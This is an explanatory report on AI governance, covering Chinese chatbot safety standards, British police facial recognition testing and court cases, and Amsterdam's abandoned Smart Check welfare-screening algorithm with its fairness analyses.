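Strong evidence for the generalisation gap gives reason to doubt any test built on a question bank, including China's. Fragmented regulation is less clearly a failure, because rules differ partly for lack of co-ordination and partly because countries want different things. To set a single world standard for chatbots, for example, countries would have to agree on whether harming a country's image is a defect.

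Describing ethical problems as security problems could still improve practice. Companies already have budgets, deadlines and incident procedures for security, and an engineer who regards fairness as someone else's job may fix an unfair result the same day if it is reported as a "vulnerability". Jiang and colleagues propose that a company decide, before deploying a system, who is responsible for approving it, auditing it and compensating people it harms. Each duty would need evidence, such as test results or logs, and a way to report problems. They also accept that automated compliance checks cannot determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or replace bodies with the power to halt a system.

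The drawback of the wording is that it includes institutions among the things to be protected, when rights often protect people against institutions. For example, ProPublica's report on racial disparities in COMPAS's errors gave people a reason to trust the courts less. Someone responsible for the security of the court system could regard that loss of trust as the damage, even though it was a reasonable response to the evidence.

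Refusing to compromise is also a better rule for software flaws than for ethics. A bank's passport checks will disadvantage somebody however strict they are. Ethics includes debating who that should be, but in security work an unresolved conflict tends to look like a weakness. The survey's accountability table assigns duties to designers, developers, deployers, users, auditors and regulators, but omits legislatures, courts and journalists, who often have to settle or expose such conflicts.

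### What ministries can supervise

The authorities cite the speed of AI's progress to justify their approach. In the preface to version 2.0, TC260 described recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", pointing to reasoning models and to efficient open-source models that almost anyone can run. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose commentary the CAC published, says the aim has grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang adds that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Economic growth also matters, and version 3.0 gives development and safety equal weight but calls innovation the first priority.

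State supervision has advantages for some of these aims. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. NIST has been much slower to revise its framework. Chinese regulators can draw on the engineers who build the models and can withhold permission from a company that does not co-operate. The state and the public have largely the same interests on weapons, since neither wants a chatbot to help terrorists make nerve gas.

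Official testing is moving in that direction. AI Safety in China reported that in February 2026 a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Chinese evaluation of such risks lagged behind America's. A participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also said that the government had raised AI safety for discussion but had not decided its position.

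Ministries are less reliable at catching failures that the state would prefer not to see. If officials deny that a river is polluted, a chatbot that repeats the denial would probably pass testing because its answer agrees with official information. A chatbot that said the water was unsafe could fail for spreading "false and harmful information". The answer that passed would harm people who drink the water, and more testing would not help, because the tests treat the official denial as correct.

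If a town's water were unsafe in a country with a free press, a newspaper might have it tested and publish the result. Residents could sue, and voters could remove the officials. China has no competitive elections, and the Communist Party supervises the media and leads the courts. AI providers must accept complaints from the public, which should reveal many ordinary faults, but a complaint to a company cannot change the list of risks the company is required to address.

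Specialists can influence the rules, and the authorities publish some drafts for comment, but the final texts can be harder to obtain. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that China's standards body has become less transparent and often delays publication. The chatbot standard went online two months after it was issued. CSET also questions how closely companies will follow the standards while they are rushing to release new models. Without published test results, it is hard for outsiders to check.

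The standard applies only to services that generate content for the public. Ministries that use AI internally and police forces that use it to watch people do not have to pass these tests, and no elected opposition can reject these uses on the public's behalf.

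## Police facial recognition in Britain: accuracy tests and legal limits

British courts have limited police use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a list of people the police are looking for. Since a 2020 ruling, forces have had a legal duty to check the software for racial and sex bias, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has measured its errors. Parliament has not yet passed a law specifically about the technology, although the government promised one in November 2026.

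### From a face to an alert

According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the police first compile a watchlist, mainly from custody photographs. The software turns each face on the watchlist into a template, a set of numbers describing the facial features. A camera then films the street, and the software finds each face in the video and makes a template of it.

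The software then compares each passer-by's template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an operator. The operator compares the two pictures and, if they seem to show the same person, can ask nearby officers to intervene. If nobody on the watchlist matches, the system deletes the passer-by's template almost immediately.

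Suppose a passer-by scores 57 against a photograph of a wanted man. The operator gets an alert if the threshold is 55, but not if it is 60. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but most systems let the police choose their own.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in 2020

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street in December 2017 and once at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces at about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, nearly all belonging to people it had no interest in. Bridges lost his case in the lower court but won on three of his five grounds of appeal.

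The first concerned how much discretion officers had. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", so published rules have to limit what officers can do. The force's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One watchlist category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which the Court of Appeal said could cover anyone of interest to them.

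Second, the force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life.

The third was bias. Public bodies must consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, and the force had never checked whether the software treated them differently. One of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He saw no sign of bias because white northern Europeans accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the true ones. But he did not know the racial makeup of the whole crowd. If it had been 99.5% white northern European, everyone else would have received three times their share of the false alerts.

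Nobody could recover that information, because the system had deleted the templates of everyone it did not match. The deletion protected privacy, but it also made it impossible to check for bias using ordinary deployments. The manufacturer also kept its training data secret, as the makers of COMPAS did with their formula. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable commercially, but it did not excuse the force from its own duty.

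The lower court was reassured because an officer reviews every alert. The appeal judges said that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers, and that the force could not learn from these reviews whether its software was biased.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the potential benefits of facial recognition were great and its effect on him was minor, according to the court's summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The judges declined to rule on a data protection policy document because the two deployments took place before the relevant law came into force. They noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

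The ruling made technical testing part of a legal duty to investigate and consider the results, but the judges did not set a standard that the software had to meet. Even error-free software would not have made its use lawful, because the rules on watchlists and locations would still have been defective.

### Testing the live systems

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) avoided the deletion problem by using volunteers. In the summer of 2022, the laboratory sent 401 people, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Most walked past the cameras about ten times. The researchers later ran the recorded video against a test watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody images. Because they knew who each volunteer was, they could count both missed matches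 and false alerts.

The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time at its default threshold of 0.6. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, it would falsely flag about 1 passer-by in 6,000. Earlier versions recognised 72% and falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, even with smaller watchlists. But at thresholds below 0.6, significantly more Black volunteers than white or Asian ones triggered false alerts, and Mansfield recommended keeping the threshold at 0.6 or above where possible.

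The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, stressed that at some settings there was no statistically significant difference between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the study had confirmed race and sex biases and merely let the police use settings that reduce them. On race, both readings are fair because the size of the disparity depends on a setting that the police control.

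The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same recordings to test Corsight's software, whose thresholds are on a different scale from NEC's. The table gives the percentage of walks past the cameras that produced a false alert with a very large watchlist of about 180,000 images.

| Group | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 | Threshold 60 |
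|---|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 1.20% | 0.52% | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| White | 0.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian | 0.71% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Black | 3.52% | 1.71% | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Black women | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |

The differences in false alerts are statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. They are not significant at 55, which some police deployments have used, and the laboratory classes the software as equitable at that threshold. However, only three volunteers had false alerts at 55, two of them Black and one Asian, which is too few to establish a bias or rule one out.

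The recordings were also limited to five bright, sunny days, and the researchers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. Even in these conditions, the share of listed volunteers recognised at threshold 55 ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the day and place. The software might do worse under a distribution shift, such as a wet January evening. The laboratory did not measure how well the system recognises people who deliberately hide their faces, so its results provide little evidence of robustness against anyone trying to evade the police.

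### False alerts among 50,000 people

The false alert rate is proportional to the size of the watchlist, so with 18,000 images it is a tenth of the rate in the table. At threshold 50, the National Physical Laboratory expects about 1 false alert per 1,900 people, or 26 in a day when 50,000 people pass the cameras. At threshold 60, it expects 1 per 20,000, or 2 to 3 in the same day.

The lower threshold also finds more of the people the police want. If 100 people on the watchlist walk past, the software should recognise about 92 of them at threshold 50 and 87 at threshold 60. Choosing 50 over 60 finds about 5 more wanted people but also produces about 24 more false alerts. If only 20 people on the watchlist walk past, it finds about 1 more, with the same 24 extra false alerts.

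Whether that is worth it depends on whom the police are looking for, what happens to the people who are wrongly flagged, and who those people are. Many people would accept 24 brief mistakes to find a missing child, but fewer would accept them to find a shoplifter. If the crowd resembled the volunteers, about 20 of the 26 false alerts at threshold 50 would be for Black women, who made up 15% of the volunteers. This estimate is rough because only ten volunteers of any background had a false alert at that setting. Choosing a threshold is a policy decision because no test can determine how to weigh the interests of people wrongly flagged against a victim's.

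The length of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. With 1,800 images instead of 18,000, even threshold 50 would produce only 2 or 3 false alerts in the day. If an officer adds thousands of minor suspects, a false alert becomes more likely for everyone who walks past. The choice of who goes on the list, which the Court of Appeal treated as a matter of legal discretion, therefore also affects accuracy.

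The length of the watchlist can change whether the software counts as fair. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that false alerts should usually be rarer than 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with the longer watchlist and 1 in 3,750 with the shorter one. The laboratory calls the first result inequitable and the second equitable, although in both cases Black women are about five times as likely as the average volunteer to be wrongly flagged. It judges fairness by whether a disparity has serious consequences in practice, which is one of several competing measures.

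### Searching stored photographs

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, comparing a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software used for these searches in the Police National Database. When a volunteer's photograph was in the test database, the software ranked the correct photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

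The harder test is a search for someone who is not in the database, where the correct result is no match. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned at least one candidate in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The figure for Black volunteers combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%).

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches, and with them the disparity between ethnic groups in false matches, but the software missed more of the correct ones. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

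A false match here usually puts at risk someone whose photograph is already in the database, rather than the person in the new picture. That person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. According to the official summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the police are confident that training and established procedures protect the public from the bias. The laboratory did not test those procedures, and experiments in other fields cast doubt on whether people reliably correct a biased system. Officials were therefore sensible to ask the police inspectorate to investigate as well. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says that a new algorithm for these searches has proved accurate and unbiased in independent tests and will be available from 2027.

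### Shaun Thompson's case

In February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because live facial recognition had confused him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. A test that compares actors with custody photographs of strangers would probably not have revealed this kind of error. Review by officers is the main safeguard against false alerts. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

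London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) paid Thompson a settlement and published a new policy in September 2024. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged that policy in the High Court. They argued that it still left officers too much discretion, citing a mathematician's analysis to show that the Met could put cameras in almost any busy part of London.

The court dismissed the claim in April 2026. It found the policy compatible with the rights to private life, free expression and assembly, Local Government Lawyer reports. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the judgment an important victory for public safety.

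The victory was limited in scope. Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of the technology, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One is whether the 2020 finding on proportionality still holds, since it concerned occasional deployments with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, whereas the police now want fixed cameras.

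### The arguments over wider use

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met tried out cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed them, and the police made 173 arrests, as SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports. The Met then planned to install such cameras in the West End, and permanent ones are due on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes plans to use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement as well. The3million, one of the groups objecting, warns that errors in official records could cause the system to flag the wrong people, a problem that better software would not fix.

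Supporters point to arrests and lower crime in Croydon. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, emphasises that a police officer makes the final decision. The government also says that its public consultation found strong support for the technology. Rowley argues that policing will fail if it cannot "keep pace with criminals through technology", as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

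The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. In another of the government's examples, police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. If the matches were correct, an accuracy test would count the other 79 stops as successes too. People will disagree about whether such checks are worthwhile, and accuracy figures such as the false alert rate do not measure that.

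Critics' main objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. Big Brother Watch calls live facial recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance" that subjects innocent people to identity checks. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that Akiko Hart, the director of the civil liberties group Liberty, wants the Met to stop using the technology until there is a law governing it. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed the improved accuracy and independent testing but called for more oversight.

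Better accuracy can also encourage more surveillance. If the false alert rate falls to a sixth of what it was, the police can scan six times as many people without wrongly flagging any more of them. But far more people can then no longer walk down a street without an identity check, so good test results cannot determine how many streets should have cameras. Inaccurate software is not preferable, though, since its errors would fall on real people, and Black women in particular.

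### The law the government has promised

The government consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. Its response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The response found public support for specific legislation, and the government promised a statutory framework with a new independent oversight body. That body would advise on standards and monitor compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would consult the body when writing a binding code of practice. Forces would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

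The law would also require the police to act on intelligence and use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This may not limit them much, because with thousands of names on the watchlist, officers could reasonably believe that on almost any day on a street as busy as Oxford Street. A stricter rule might require a reason to expect particular people, but permanent cameras would be hard to justify under such a rule.

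William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. He has also seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways. In its announcement, the government does not say who will choose the threshold, so forces could use the same tested software at different thresholds and get very different numbers of false alerts.

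The government plans to include the proposals in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament when Webster commented in mid-November. Meanwhile, it is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. By the time Parliament votes on whether and where the police may scan faces, the cameras will already be in use on many more streets, and the police would have to withdraw them if Parliament voted against their use.

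## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: fairness tests, a citizens' council and the city's decision

Amsterdam built a program called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to screen applications for welfare benefits, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Before the trial, the city tested the program for bias, hired consultants and sought advice from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. A year before the trial began, the council told the city to stop.

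### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations.

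The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. City staff projected that the program would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

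Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020, a court in The Hague also ruled that SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts.

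Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The final version excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can be a proxy for ethnic background. A score above 0.56 marked an application as "investigation-worthy". *Researchworthiness*, the program's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), describes three human steps after that. One employee would check whether the flagged case deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

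The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate score for each feature and adds them up. Staff could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had raised the total. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) doubt that this explains much, because the way the model arrives at each feature's score is still a black box and an applicant contesting a decision could do little with a statistical account of it. They also found it unclear why the city had not considered simple fixed rules, which are easier to explain.

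### Advice to stop

The Participation Council had up to 15 members and advised the city on work and welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to end it.

Goelzer (2024) sets out the reasons in *Slimme Check*, an article for the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam. The members considered it discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of risk. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

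The developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. In spring 2023 the city entered Smart Check in the public register, which partly met the objection about transparency but did little about democratic control. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said they were "being informed" and had no vote on it.

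The Participation Council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, but the city did not accept this. At that rate, the city would score 1,600 people, roughly the number in the later pilot, to find about 48 fraudulent applications. The city could fairly reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes. Someone still had to decide how many prevented errors would justify scoring everyone who asks for help.

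Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He saw "too much emotion" in the group and thought its members feared another scandal. He may have been right about their fears, but these had a factual basis, and the members had given reasons he could have answered.

### Four ways to measure unfairness

The city trained the first model on 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that took part in the joint investigation, published results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

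| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, which was worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag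 a man than a woman.

The table's figures also imply what share of each group was worth investigating. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, or 43.88% of those not worth investigating. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so about 60% were. For Dutch applicants, the same calculation (13.70 divided by 25.86) shows that about 53% were not worth investigating, so about 47% were.

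Because of this difference, the measures conflict. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, 400 non-Dutch and 530 Dutch people are not worth investigating. The model wrongly flags 137 of the Dutch applicants, so to satisfy the city's measure it would have to wrongly flag 137 non-Dutch applicants too. But 137 is 34% of 400 and 26% of 530, so non-Dutch people who are not worth investigating would still be more likely to be flagged. Giving both groups a 26% risk would mean wrongly flagging about 103 non-Dutch applicants. The model would then fail the city's measure, because it would wrongly flag more Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

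The false discovery rate would also become less equal. If the model still correctly flagged 354 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the 137 wrong flags would make up 28% of all flags in that group. The rate for Dutch applicants is 40%, so the gap would grow from about 6 points to about 12.

Better predictions can narrow all four gaps, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole and says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody, and the gap in the share of each group flagged would fall from about 18 points to 13. But as long as the groups differ and the model wrongly flags some people, at least one gap will remain.

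The 60% and 47% figures also depend on human judgement. City officials admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the 60% would be too high, and none of the four measures would reveal it, because all four are calculated as if the labels were correct.

### A correction for nationality

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, that is, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 50 of them worth investigating, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 50 as 1.1 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.92, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Both groups would then count as having 55 cases worth investigating in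 100, and features that correlate with nationality would be less useful for the model's predictions.

In tests on the 2021–2022 applications, reweighting removed most of the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had never checked whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants before reweighting, and that reweighting widened the gap.

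Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could be fair to migrants and to women and still be unfair to migrant women. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 migrant women, 8 migrant men, 8 Dutch women and 20 Dutch men. In total, it wrongly flags 28 women and 28 men, and 28 migrants and 28 Dutch people. Separate tests for sex and nationality would show no bias, although migrant women are two and a half times as likely as migrant men to be wrongly flagged. Testers can check such combinations, but each further division leaves fewer people in every group.

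### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased them and that its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to lead to a case worth investigating. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

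Part of the problem was a distribution shift between the training cases and ordinary applications. The training cases came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, so more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy". Under the old process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

Suppose, for example, that a model finds 60% of the cases worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the others. In 1,000 training cases, half of them worth investigating, it flags 300 correctly and 150 wrongly. In 1,000 ordinary applications, 70 of them worth investigating, it flags 42 correctly and 279 wrongly. Wrong flags rise from a third of all flags to 87%, although the model has not changed.

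Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have dealt with the excess flags by raising the threshold. At a higher threshold, the model in the example might correctly flag 28 of the 70 cases (40%) and wrongly flag 28 of the other people (3%).

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The correction may have worked only for the cases on which the developers based it. Reweighting balanced the groups among people whom officials had already investigated, which does not guarantee balance among everyone who applies. A good result on a fairness test, like one on an accuracy test, may therefore not carry over to new people.

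### Two accounts of the results

The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, Smart Check "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The accounts also differ on whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with earlier applications, and any difference might have come from a change in who applied. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its less favourable account is easier to check.

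Journalists and the city may disagree less about bias than it seems, because a report of a gap in wrongful flags can be accurate even if the gap does not prove discrimination. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% more women than men (100 versus 82). Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

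After a records request in January 2023, the city handed over its code, models and documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the unusual arrangement that let outsiders examine the results. Journalists wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. From the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for eight ways of dividing applicants, before and after reweighting, the journalists discovered the bias against parents.

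The method has weaknesses. The city could have supplied false numbers, although the journalists saw no sign of this and the results largely matched internal reports. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those it had published. Even so, the arrangement was much better than secrecy. *Applied and Filtered* notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in actual use, and the journalists had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material elsewhere.

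It also depended on the city's co-operation, because officials ran the tests and could have refused. A resident who consulted the register instead would have learned much less, since the entry omits the pilot's results. Last changed in September 2025, it marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the statement that the system treats groups more equally than the old process and assesses applications better than staff do.

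### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the city council that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination.

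De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. A longer test would have given stronger evidence. If the pilot lasted four months, another year at the same pace would have quadrupled the number of applications. The 22% gap in the example above would then arise by chance only about once in 200 times. But the extra evidence would have come from people who needed money and might face a needless investigation.

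More data could not have fully met the alderman's condition, because no test can establish with certainty that a model does not discriminate. If the city had applied that condition strictly from the start, it would never have run a pilot. Groot Wassink later gave a more political reason, saying he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that turned out to contain "enormous bias". An elected politician is entitled to set a standard that engineers cannot meet, but setting it earlier would have saved the city money. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

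A city council committee discussed the final evaluation on 14 February 2024. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for another session on how the model worked, which took place in March. On 17 April the council agreed with the alderman that the city should not extend the pilot or develop Smart Check further.

### Can a better model answer an objection to its purpose?

Andrew Selbst and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps", mistakes that engineers make when they separate a technical problem from its social setting. The traps help distinguish objections to Smart Check that better engineering could address from those it could not.

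The portability trap is using a model outside the setting it was built for. Smart Check's developers trained it on people already under investigation and then applied it to everyone. Training it on a more representative set of cases might have helped.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold. Amsterdam equalised wrongful flags across groups, but most of the harm comes from what happens after a flag. A month's delay in payments is worse for a parent with no savings than for someone whose family can help, so the same number of wrongful flags may harm one group more than another. With enough information, the city could have measured that harm too.

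The other traps are harder to fix through engineering. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) defines the ripple effect trap as a failure to understand how a technology affects the social system around it. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct. Training and human review might reduce that risk, but nobody can test for it using old applications.

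The formalism trap is assuming that mathematics can fully capture a social idea. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that fairness also depends on procedure and on whether people can contest a decision. The city could equalise the false positive share without giving applicants any say in whether that was the right measure. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) warns that presenting fairness as a trade-off to be solved with mathematics gives the answer special legitimacy. Smart Check's early results had some of that effect. De Koning said the city could continue "because it was fair", but the test had shown only that the model was fairer by one measure on one set of applications.

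The solutionism trap is a failure to recognise that the best answer may not involve technology. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council and other advocates thought the real problems were the rising cost of living, the city's distrust of people on welfare, and the requirement that they document every change in their circumstances. Removing age from the model addressed none of these. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that algorithmic fairness often leaves in place the conditions that cause much of the harm.

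Improving a system technically can still partly answer objections to its purpose. The Participation Council called Smart Check disproportionate, and proportionality depends partly on results. If the system had halved needless investigations, the case against it would have been weaker. But de Zwart also questioned whether a city may use past data to judge how its citizens will behave, and a lower error rate would not answer that objection. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) calls this kind of position "ethical refusal", the view that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair.

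De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply, so he was not objecting to algorithms in general. Such a program might use similar methods and some of the same data. It would also make mistakes, but a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary offer of help.

The traps do not determine whether Smart Check's purpose was legitimate. The city has to protect public money, and its spokesperson said that national law obliges municipalities to punish people for mistakes. A majority of the city council might reasonably have decided that some automated screening was worthwhile. IJmker complained that the council had not yet set policy on such questions, including how the city should regard profiling and what counts as bias. She worried that the project's "many protocols" had obscured these questions.

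### The caseworkers' own bias

The best argument for continuing the pilot was that the existing process was also biased. While building Smart Check, the city had measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Cities rarely make this comparison before they introduce an algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by ending the pilot, the city chose to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

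The pilot did not show that caseworkers were fairer than Smart Check. One argument for caseworkers is that their mistakes vary and may partly cancel out, whereas a faulty model applies the same mistake to every application. But the city had found a consistent pattern in its caseworkers' mistakes, and their habits are harder to adjust than a model's weights. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. The Participation Council's objection to treating applicants as suspects also applies to the caseworkers' screening, which continued after the city dropped the software.

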